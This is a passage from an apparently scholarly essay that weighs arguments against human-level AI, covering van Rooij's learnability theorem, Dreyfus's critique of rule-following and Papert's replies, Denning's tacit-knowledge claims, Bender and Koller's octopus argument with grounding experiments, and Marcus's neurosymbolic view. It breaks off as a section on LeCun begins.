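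This is hard to reconcile with the low standard in their own theorem. Almost every possible string of letters would be a senseless reply to a question, so random guessing would score close to zero. Language models usually give replies that a person might have given, so they do far better than guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the problem may be solvable for simple situations and becomes hopeless only as situations grow more complex. But the theorem doesn't give the level of complexity at which this happens, so it can't support a prediction about the next few decades.

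They also say that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. This may be true but matter very little. If each situation is described by 100 binary digits, a program that is wrong in only one out of every billion situations would still be wrong in more than 10²¹ of them.

Their case that AGI isn't inevitable is stronger. A record of improvement doesn't guarantee that AGI will arrive, though some AI companies have suggested that it is bound to if current methods keep improving. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But AGI could still be feasible, or even likely.

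### A machine that could exist but that nobody could build

If the theorem held for human behavior, it would go further than method skepticism, because it would cover every way of learning from examples, including ones not yet invented. It still wouldn't establish the impossibility thesis, because the proof assumes that a human-like program exists, and a computer could run that program if someone found it by luck.

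For van Rooij and colleagues, the difficulty is finding the program, whereas the computing-time objection in Campero and colleagues' scheme is that the program would take too long to run.

The theorem also doesn't rule out finding the program with more than examples. An engineer with a good theory of the mind, or a detailed map of a brain, would know more than Ingenia does and might not have to search through every possible program. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia may use any means, but the only information about people she receives is a supply of examples. The theorem is therefore not enough to support their broader conclusion that nobody can automate the creation of minds.

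### The premises the theorem needs

The argument rules out AGI by learning only if matching human intelligence requires reproducing the way people behave. Van Rooij and colleagues have good reason to care about human-like behavior, since they want to know whether AI systems can serve as models of human thought. But engineers who want a machine that can do people's work may not care whether it behaves like a person.

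The argument also requires that human behavior is as hard to learn as the hardest data a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy attacks this premise, and van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved it. The example of children suggests that it is false, at least for a learner with the right built-in structure.

The assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions is much safer. But even with that assumption, a prediction about real engineers holds only if the difficulty becomes overwhelming at the level of complexity people deal with in ordinary life. To show that it does, van Rooij and colleagues would need evidence about human behavior as well as a theorem.

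## Dreyfus: human skill does not follow rules

Van Rooij and colleagues ask whether a program could learn human behavior from examples. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began writing about AI in the 1960s, most researchers instead wrote down facts and rules for a computer to apply, an approach now known as symbolic AI. Dreyfus, who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, thought this would fail for most of what people do, because people don't do it by following rules.

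He took this idea from phenomenology, a school of philosophy that describes experience as people live it. The phenomenologists Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that people mostly deal with the world through practical know-how and only sometimes think about it as a set of facts.

### Simon's predictions and the comparison with alchemy

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared such predictions with the results. He found early successes followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He considered machine translation, on which five government agencies had spent about $16 million, the clearest failure. In chess, a ten-year-old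 beginner had beaten the program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw.

Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got mercury out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. The comparison does not rule out success by other methods, since Dreyfus noted that physicists did eventually make gold from lead, but had to work on the atomic nucleus.

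Dreyfus thought programs lacked three human abilities. First, people keep many facts in the background of their attention without checking them one by one. Someone betting on a horse may consider only its age, jockey and past races, but will take notice if told that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. He argued that a program would never finish checking every such possibility, but would sometimes miss the one that mattered if it ignored some of them. Second, people can tell what is essential to a problem. Third, they can leave an idea vague until they need to make it more precise. A chess player can see that a piece is in danger without first defining "danger" for every possible position.

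### How an expert drives a car

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, described how people acquire skills. Someone learning to drive a manual car might start with the rule "shift into second gear at ten miles an hour". This works on a flat road but not on a steep hill. The instructor can add an exception for hills, but then the driver needs another for icy hills, and so on. With practice, the driver starts to shift by the sound of the engine, which the instructor can point out but can't define.

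An expert driver who approaches a bend too fast on a wet road eases off the accelerator without working out a safe speed from the angle of the bend and the state of the road. The driver may be unable to say what revealed the danger, and one who tries to explain will often fall back on the rules that beginners use. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words.

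The brothers also had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own, which suggests he wasn't consciously calculating his moves.

But a person might follow rules quickly and unconsciously. The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, pointed out that we can learn little about the mechanisms in our brains from our experience. A clear blue sky looks continuous, although the retina detects it with separate cells. Dreyfus needed another argument to show that experts don't follow unconscious rules.

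### The four assumptions

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed four assumptions to AI researchers and argued that none of them was justified.

The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in separate steps, with neurons acting as on/off switches. A neuron does either fire or not, but Dreyfus argued that its firing rate, which can vary continuously, may carry the information, so the brain may be more like an analog computer. This was a good objection, but few AI researchers still held the assumption by the 1970s.

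The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information. Dreyfus thought that confusing two meanings of "information" made this seem more plausible. In ordinary speech, information has meaning. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, a bit only specifies which of two equally likely alternatives occurred, so nonsense can contain as much information as a sensible message. Dreyfus added that a scientist may need equations to describe what a brain does, but it doesn't follow that the brain solves them, just as planets don't solve equations to stay in orbit.

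Dreyfus's main objection was a regress. If all intelligent behavior requires rules, then applying a rule intelligently requires another rule, and so on. One could stop the regress by saying that people apply the most basic rules automatically. Dreyfus replied that if people can do this without instructions, they may not need instructions for skilled behavior either. This is a good reply to the claim that behavior *must* come from rules, but it leaves open whether behavior does come from rules, because a computer's circuits also carry out basic instructions without needing further ones.

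The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can be expressed formally, so a computer could behave intelligently by following rules even if people don't follow rules. Rapaport quotes a version of it from the 1955 proposal for the workshop that gave AI its name. The proposal offers the conjecture that any part of intelligence can in principle be described exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. Dreyfus complained that later researchers treated such ideas as axioms rather than conjectures.

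Dreyfus objected that rules depend on context. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in an operating room and another in a fight. A program with different rules for each setting would first have to recognize the setting, but the clues, such as a table or a person in a mask, also mean different things in different settings. He concluded that the program would need ever broader contexts, and that the programmer would have to spell out everything people take for granted.

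The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, so a computer can store them one at a time. Dreyfus replied that people never encounter such facts. They notice things because of what they need and are doing, and their needs aren't fixed. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he didn't need before they met.

Dreyfus accepted that a computer could take in a scene as separate dots, like those of a television picture, but he denied that anyone had shown it could put the dots back together into meaningful objects by following rules.

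### The frame problem

Storing facts separately causes trouble as soon as something changes. Suppose a robot's memory contains the facts that a tray is on the table, the walls are white and the door is shut. The robot carries the tray into the kitchen. A rule may specify that this changes where the tray is, but it doesn't follow logically that the walls are still white. The programmer has to add a statement that the walls stay white, another that the door stays shut, and so on. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, this could take nearly 100,000 statements.

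John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. Having the program assume that nothing changes unless a rule says so isn't enough, because actions have side effects that the rules may not mention. The cup moves with the tray, even if the rule for moving trays doesn't mention cups. Coffee may also spill on the floor and make it slippery. The program has to find side effects like these without checking every fact it has stored.

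Dreyfus thought people avoid the frame problem because they don't start with separate facts. They are always already in a situation that makes sense to them, and they update it when something significant happens. This seems an accurate description of what carrying a tray is like, but it doesn't explain how the brain picks out what is significant. (Jaeger's answer, that things matter to organisms because they have to stay alive, has the same gap.)

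### Papert's reply and the chess game

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". While one of his later articles was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game with his 1965 claim as its only comment.

Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. The sentence did only describe them, but he had also written that AI was close to its limit. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) argued that this left him with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus had put the limit in the wrong place. If only a world champion would count, a machine could be as good as most people and still be below the limit, so researchers who hoped for ordinary human ability weren't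 deluding themselves.

Papert made a similar point about the horse race. A program that ignores some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will other intelligent people. Dreyfus had compared computers with an imaginary person who never overlooks anything.

Papert also thought that Dreyfus paid too little attention to numbers. Dreyfus regarded checkers as well suited to computers and chess as mostly beyond them. Papert suggested that a player has about 7 legal moves on average in checkers and about 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead therefore involves roughly 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. A faster computer or a better way of discarding bad moves can make up for this difference.

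These are strong replies, and Papert was right about chess. But he also insisted that AI was not stagnating, and he underestimated how hard it would be to give programs common sense.

### Whether Dreyfus thought AI was impossible

Papert quotes a 1967 article in which Dreyfus denied claiming that "no computer could produce intelligent behavior". Dreyfus considered the brain an information-processing device and said his argument was only about digital computers. But the impossibility thesis is also about digital computers, so his denial doesn't settle whether he held it.

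In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that there are "in principle reasons why artificial intelligence can never be completely realized", because human needs are partly indeterminate, while a digital machine is always in some determinate state. This is a poor reason, because something determinate can represent something indeterminate. A photograph of fog can be blurred even though every dot in it has an exact color, and Papert noted that the letter *x* is a definite symbol although it can stand for an unknown number.

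Other passages in the same book point toward method skepticism. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle calculate the physical and chemical processes in the brain, but he objected that such a simulation wouldn't help psychologists explain the mind. Even if he was right, the simulation might still behave intelligently. He also left open whether a computer could start out like a child and learn, though he ruled out programming adult intelligence directly.

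Dreyfus described each of the four assumptions as a hypothesis "to be tested by the success of such work". If that is right, no one can know in advance that the work will fail. Yet he also thought he could refute three of the assumptions by philosophical argument. It seems fairest to conclude that he asserted the impossibility thesis for digital computers, but that his better arguments support only method skepticism.

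This fits what he wrote about neural networks. In 1972 he had already suggested that the brain might be a network of randomly connected neurons, and that a computer could simulate such a network without rules like Simon's. *Mind over Machine* mainly criticized expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied. In an essay on the history of AI, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted researchers who used logic to solve problems with those who simulated neurons and studied learning.

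By 1992, when Dreyfus published a new edition called *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he agreed that networks could capture some of the tendencies and attitudes that make up expertise. But he doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it had needs and a body like theirs.

In 2007 Dreyfus said of his opponents, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." That year he also published *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*. He criticized the roboticist Rodney Brooks's robots, which had no stored model of the world, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and didn't learn what was relevant. He was more hopeful about the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's models of how a whole brain settles into patterns of activity. But he thought a successful model would also have to include human desires, pleasures,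 pains, ways of moving and culture. These requirements are very demanding, but they describe what would fix AI, so they aren't an argument that AI is impossible.

### What machines have since done with skill and common sense

Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus had been right about the timetable. But he had also argued that a chess program without a human tolerance for ambiguity would either play crudely or get stuck in a loop, and Deep Blue did neither. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so it didn't need to play as people do.

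DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, is more relevant to Dreyfus's account of skill. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no advice on how to play well. It played millions of games against itself and used the results to adjust a neural network that judged positions and suggested moves. It then beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. Nobody wrote rules for its judgments, and they would be hard to turn into rules. This supports Dreyfus's view that expertise doesn't require explicit rules, but it also shows that a digital computer can have this kind of expertise, at least in chess.

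Translation is a better test of common sense. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus cited, thought that no program could correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. The translator has to know that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen and infer that "pen" means a playpen. Language models now routinely handle sentences like this. They can also usually say where a cup is after someone carries the tray it was on into the kitchen, without a list of everything that stayed the same.

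In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus used a table to sort intelligent activities into four groups. The last includes solving riddles, translating natural language and recognizing distorted patterns. He wrote that people learn these things from well-chosen examples, and under "Kinds of Program" he entered "None". Programs now do all three, so he was wrong that digital computers couldn't. He was right about how these abilities are learned, since most of those programs also learned from examples.

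Physical skill is harder to judge. According to Papert, Dreyfus had argued that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against human players. It beat all the beginners it faced but lost to all the advanced players. A robot that plays one game in a prepared room also doesn't show that robots can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. (Marcus, LeCun and Chollet doubt that today's learning systems can deal with new situations as people do.)

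The success of neural networks undermines the psychological assumption, since networks can behave intelligently without rules like Simon's. But Dreyfus also asked whether human behavior, however people produce it, could be described in a formalism that a digital machine can use. A trained network is such a formalism, and by his own test of success, networks are evidence for this weaker form of the epistemological assumption.

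### Denning's revival of the argument

The computer scientist Peter Denning returns to tacit knowledge in *Turing's Mistake* (2026), a short book. He blames Turing for the belief that human intelligence can exist without a body and could therefore emerge in software. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, sets out his main claims, which don't all have the same force:

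| Denning's claim | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Cyc project collected 25 million common-sense entries over 40 years, and they weren't enough to make expert systems into experts | Method skepticism | It concerns facts that people write down |
| Common sense, everyday interaction, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture all elude machine learning | Method skepticism | It leaves other methods open |
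| Nobody knows how to encode a violinist's skill | Method skepticism | Somebody might find out |
| Larger language models won't acquire human culture or achieve what Turing's test was meant to show | Method skepticism | It concerns one kind of system |
| Language models manipulate words without understanding them | Method skepticism as stated | The reason given, that words aren't meanings, resembles Searle's and might extend to every program |
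| A robot without a biological body can't grasp how a musician feels | Impossibility thesis, for experience | It excludes every machine that isn't alive |
| Computation needs encoded data, and tacit knowledge by its nature resists encoding | Impossibility thesis | It covers every program |

Cyc is good evidence for Dreyfus's view of symbolic AI. Denning's claim about Turing's test is harder to defend after Jones and Bergen's study of GPT-4.5, at least for short conversations.

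The claim about encoding, which Denning calls the representation problem, matters most for whether computers can ever think. But knowledge can be encoded even if nobody can put it into words. A violinist may be unable to explain how she plays, but a recording captures the result, and sensors could record her arm movements. A network could learn from thousands of such recordings.

Denning himself expects neural networks to develop a "machine tacit knowledge" that people can't understand. If so, a computer can have knowledge that nobody has put into words. He could reply that this wouldn't be *human* tacit knowledge, because human knowledge depends on a human body, but then he would need to explain why the machine's kind can't support equally good performance. He also says we have no idea what to measure in our bodies to find our tacit knowledge, but our current ignorance doesn't show that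 the knowledge can't be encoded in any form.

### Two meanings of "rule"

Dreyfus's argument assumes that nobody can put human skill into explicit rules and that the machine in question has only explicit rules. Both assumptions are plausible for the programs he criticized in 1965. Simon's programs and, later, Cyc depended on knowledge that people could write down, which doesn't include everything a good driver knows.

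The second premise is less clear for a neural network. The computer running it follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of these rules is about driving. This resembles Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behavior.

If a "rule" is an instruction about the task that somebody could state, then the premise that human skill does not follow rules is probably true, but the premise that computers follow rules is false of neural networks. If a rule is any exact step that a machine carries out, then every digital computer follows rules, but the premise about human skill would have to mean that no series of exact steps, however long, could produce skilled behavior. Dreyfus never proved that, and AlphaZero is a counterexample for chess.

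## Bender and Koller: meaning cannot be learned from text alone

Language models learn from text rather than from rules that people write down. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form, such as text, has "a priori no way to learn meaning", because the text doesn't contain what its words mean. Other researchers were describing the best-known models at the time, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, as understanding language.

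### Form, meaning and communicative intent

Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on paper, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with words, such as informing someone, getting them to do something or socializing. Bender and Koller represent meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, which is a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey. Understanding e means working out i. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, so the intent concerns something outside language.

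People can use the same words with different intents, so Bender and Koller also recognize a conventional meaning, which stays the same in every use. Listeners combine it with what they know about the situation to work out what the speaker intends. If a friend says that a photographer asked him to "do a Napoleon", the listener must infer that the photographer wanted him to pose with a hand inside his coat. Conventional meanings also depend on things outside language, because people must be able to check a sentence against the world, or a model of it, to see whether it is true.

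Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of characters or words. Its training data contain many expressions (e) but no communicative intents (i). They argue that more text wouldn't help, much as lengthening a list of telephone numbers doesn't reveal whose numbers they are.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

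O handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But it has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A may be satisfied, but only because she gives the reply a meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

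Searle's room gives perfect answers without understanding, whereas Bender and Koller expected their octopus to be caught, because they thought any system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. This prediction has held up badly as models have improved. When they gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" It also couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", which they thought was beyond any pure language model. But OpenAI's GPT-3, announced the same year as their paper and trained only to predict text, could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Language models now also give sensible advice about bears.

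Bender and Koller reasoned that O would need to memorize infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say. But a system that finds a general pattern doesn't have to memorize every case. Their claim about meaning could still be right. An octopus that had tapped every cable in the world might know hundreds of stories about bears and give good advice, yet be unable to recognize one.

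### One way of training, not all machines

Bender and Koller use two smaller thought experiments to show what their argument covers. In the first, a model learns from all the valid Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any of the programs do, and then has to run a program. In the second, a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, since the training data leave out what the model would need. They say that text alone also leaves out what a model would need to learn meaning.

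If the argument works, it covers every possible design and any amount of text, since it doesn't depend on the faults of BERT or GPT-2. But it applies only to learning from one kind of data, and it would apply equally to a person who had nothing else to learn from. Bender and Koller accept that a computer could learn meaning from data that connect words with other things. They even concede that a system built to recognize the unit tests in GitHub's code could learn something about what programs mean, because these tests specify the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Their position is therefore method skepticism limited to one kind of training, and it doesn't support the impossibility thesis.

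### The symbol grounding problem

The argument builds on a puzzle that the psychologist Stevan Harnad set out in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition just leads to more symbols. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone learning a second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a language they already know and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, whose position is closer to that of a program that only manipulates symbols.

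Harnad believed the problem could be solved. A system could learn from its senses which features distinguish horses from other things, and connect the word "horse" with those features. He suggested neural networks for this kind of learning. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, the system can learn what "zebra" means from words alone, through the description "a horse with stripes."

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI, whereas Searle's argument also covers neural networks. They raise Harnad's question again for language models, which turn text into long lists of numbers called vectors. They ask whether the vectors of a model that has learned only from text are ever about dogs or rainstorms, or only about patterns in language.

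### Meaning as relations among words

Perhaps much of meaning lies in how words relate to one another. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls this inferential semantics and contrasts it with referential semantics, which connects words with things. Someone who knows that buying a car means buying a vehicle has some inferential knowledge, even if they have never seen a car. The researchers Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think that language models learn this part of meaning, and note that many meaningful words, such as "nevertheless", don't seem to refer to anything.

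Bender and Koller define meaning in a way that excludes relations among words, and Landgrebe and Smith told Søgaard that in a machine such relations are just syntax. The dispute is partly about whether to call these relations meaning or syntax. But there is a lot to learn from them. A person blind from birth can know that scarlet is more like orange than like blue, and can use color words sensibly in conversation. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that this person's other senses connect many other words with the world.

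Some of these relations are harder to learn than others. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* reports that models trained on artificial languages reproduced the relations in meaning between expressions when each expression always stood for the same thing, but did worse when what it stood for depended on context. The meaning of phrases like "do a Napoleon" also depends on context.

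### Traces of the world in text

Text is more like a record of every phone call than a list of phone numbers, because people's words follow patterns that come from the world they are talking about. The list doesn't reveal whose numbers they are, but the record might. For example, a number that hundreds of people ring on Friday evenings probably belongs to a restaurant. Søgaard adds that language models are generally too small to memorize all their training data. To predict text well, they need a more compact way of representing what it describes.

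An early experiment used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in millions of games, each recorded only as a list of the squares played. The network received no information about the board or the colors of the pieces. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe misidentified roughly 2 percent of squares, compared with about a quarter when the first network was untrained. When the researchers altered the first network's internal activity to represent a different position, it mostly predicted moves that were legal in that position.

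Researchers have since looked inside full-sized language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of activity associated with Texas that helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a pattern associated with California, the answer became "Sacramento". They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

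These experiments are good evidence that networks trained to predict sequences can represent the structure of what the sequences describe, but weaker evidence about reference. Othello is an especially favorable case because a square on the board is little more than its relations to the other squares and the rules, whereas a dog is more than the relations between the word "dog" and other words. The researchers also knew what Texas was before they looked for it in the model, so finding it there is weaker evidence that the model itself connects the representation to the place.

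### Matching words with pictures

Søgaard goes further and argues that structure can provide reference. He imagines a radio with a tiny camera. From talk shows, the radio learns that people use "violet" and "purple" in similar ways, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in different ones. The camera shows it how similar the colors look. If the two patterns of similarity are close enough, the radio can match words with colors even though nobody has ever pointed to a color and named it.

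This works only if the pattern isn't too symmetrical. Suppose we know only that two things are alike and a third is different from both. We can match the third with "airplane", but we can't tell which of the others is the cat and which is the dog. Adding more things, such as a wolf and a lion, may let us tell which is which.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, came close to carrying out Bender and Koller's experiment with unconnected photographs. For ten categories, such as cats and airplanes, they used a vision model to measure how similar the pictures in each category were to those in the others, and a language model to measure how similar the category names were to each other. They then searched all 3.6 million ways of pairing the names with the groups of pictures for the one that made the two sets of similarities agree best. With the best vision model,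 80 percent of the pairs were correct on one collection of images and 100 percent on another, compared with 10 percent expected from random pairing.

In that test, people had already sorted the pictures into categories. When a program did the sorting, the best system labeled 51.1 percent of pictures correctly, still far above chance. Accuracy fell as the number of categories grew, even though Schnaus and colleagues had selected categories they knew matched well. The language models also had some indirect help, because their training included pairs of captions people had written for the same photograph.

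In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used pictures and their captions to measure how closely text and image models agree in general. For each pair, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many belonged to the same pairs. The average overlap was 13.5 percent when they searched among 1,024 pairs, but 0.8 percent among 15 million. Agreement between two vision models, measured the same way, stayed about the same as the number of pairs grew.

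The larger collection is a much stricter test because it contains many near-identical candidates. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find cars at the same angle, while the language model finds captions that name the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models agree about broad categories but organize the details differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions remove this difference. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) is somewhat more favorable, reporting that newer language models agree better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative, though still much less than two models of the same kind agree with each other. Text and image models may also agree on some finer details. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that when people prefer one picture to another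 for a caption, the preferred picture also matches the caption more closely in the models' representations.

Bender and Koller wrote that, without some signal of what speakers intend, the form of English sentences contains no information about which things in the world they refer to. That now looks too strong, at least for broad categories. But the matching also needed a vision model. A system with only text has no second pattern to compare with its own, so it still couldn't pick out a coconut.

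### Reference through other people

People can refer to things they have never encountered. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but we can talk about him because we got his name from people who got it from others, in a chain going back to those who knew him. Some philosophers think a language model's words refer in the same way, since the model learned them from us. Søgaard accepts both explanations, and thinks structure works better for words for things like colors and chains for names.

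Direct contact therefore can't be necessary for every word. But a person who says "Aristotle" intends to talk about the man others call by that name, and Bender and Koller would deny that a language model intends anything. On their view, the model would pass on the name without referring to anyone, as a photocopier does.

### Systems that learn from more than text

Most leading chatbots no longer learn only by predicting text. Many also learn from images, and some from sound. Companies also train them on people's ratings of their answers and on whether the code they write passes tests. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply directly to these systems. They wrote that a system trained on other data as well as form could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend. They called research on learning from photographs and from interaction "an exciting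 avenue", and gave the example of recorded conversations labeled by whether they succeeded. Users' ratings are similar to those labels, and running code provides information about what the code does, which the model in the Java example lacked.

These data may still leave out a lot. A caption connects words with a picture, but not with the reason someone wrote them. Bender and Koller also cite evidence that children need other people to learn a language. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a person spoke to them, but not when they heard a recording. Television has pictures and sound, so if machines learned as children do, adding video to text wouldn't be enough. But language models learn grammar from text alone, which no child does, so children are a poor guide to what machines need.

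Some philosophers, including Coelho Mollo and Millière, think that training on human feedback can give a model's words reference. Søgaard objects that feedback might leave a model unchanged if its answers were already as good as they could be. Two models could then be identical even though only one model's words referred to anything. Defenders could accept this and say that reference depends on history, as it does for the name "Aristotle", but then the models' behavior would not reveal which one's words referred.

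Bender still calls chatbots "synthetic text-extruding machines". The 2020 argument alone doesn't justify this description of a system that also learns from images and feedback. She could add that ratings only teach a system which text people like, not what the text means. This is a reasonable worry about ratings, but less convincing for a robot that gets feedback on whether it brought the right cup.

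### Something outside language

Bender and Koller's argument depends on their working definition of meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. This definition fits words for objects, such as "coconut", better than connecting words such as "nevertheless". If relations among words are also part of meaning, a system can learn that part from text, and the argument applies only to the rest.

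The argument also assumes that the system has no access, even indirect, to anything outside language. The experiments with pictures suggest that text carries more information about the world than Bender and Koller allowed. The assumption is false for a system that has a camera or can act and observe the results. To extend the conclusion to such a system, someone would have to show that it still learns too little from what it sees and does about what people intend when they speak.

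## Marcus, LeCun and Chollet: today's language models are not enough

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from text. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet make broader criticisms that also apply to models that learn from pictures and human ratings. Like Dreyfus, they think the leading method of their day leaves out something essential. But all three expect machines to reach human intelligence eventually, and each recommends a way to get there.

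Marcus is a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University. LeCun, a computer scientist at the same university, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent about twelve years leading AI research at Meta. Chollet wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, and co-founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes tests of machine intelligence.

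### Marcus: rules that hold for every case

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus described a small network that learned to copy binary numbers. All its training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When it received 1111, it answered 1110, because the part of the network that produced the last digit had learned only to output 0. People who see the same examples usually conclude that the output always matches the input.

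Marcus thinks people can do this because they use variables, as in the equation *y* = *x*, which holds even for numbers nobody has tried. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he writes that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalization, while symbolic systems such as equations and computer code are the reverse. He proposes combining the two in neurosymbolic AI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus call this the most promising path to systems that both recognize patterns and reason reliably.

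A language model has seen far more varied examples than the copying network, so it won't make that mistake. It is harder to tell whether it has learned general rules or has just seen more cases. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the difficulty. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, so 3 discs take 7 moves and 10 take 1,023, but the same method works for any number of discs.

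In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading models solved small versions of the puzzle and failed completely on larger ones. Marcus publicized the result as evidence for his view. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move, which people would also struggle to do without a mistake. When asked for a short program instead, models could write one that solves the puzzle for any number of discs.

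Such a program contains the kind of variables that Marcus had been recommending, so he counts this as a success for his remedy. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues the same about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Leaked source code showed that the language model runs inside a conventional program. One file has 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, where what the program does next depends on some condition. Marcus thinks Claude Code is better than its predecessors because of this symbolic code, not because of scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data.

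The branch points alone don't show this. A word processor also contains many if-then rules, and nobody thinks they make it intelligent. To find out what the symbolic code contributes, someone would have to run the same program with a weaker language model, and then run the original model with a simpler program. Marcus doesn't offer this comparison.

Whether Marcus's predictions have come true depends on how one reads them. His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better than its predecessor. Marcus now says he predicted only that deep learning would need neurosymbolic methods as a supplement. That prediction has held up fairly well, but the essay's title suggested that progress was about to stop. In a 2025 New York Times essay, *How to Rethink A.I.*, he acknowledged that scaling "worked for a while",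 though he thought it could help only to a degree.

Marcus had also collected questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and later versions soon answered most of them correctly. He replied that the newer models had seen more examples of how people use words but still had no model of the world. He may be right, but then his lists of mistakes were never a good test of his theory.

A bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage will be a better one. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing a long program without bugs, and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang had given no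 evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten tasks seem to require superintelligence. The Nobel-caliber discovery is a fair example, since hardly anybody makes one. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on the list in 2024, so Marcus did not invent it to dismiss the latest models.

### LeCun: predicting the results of actions

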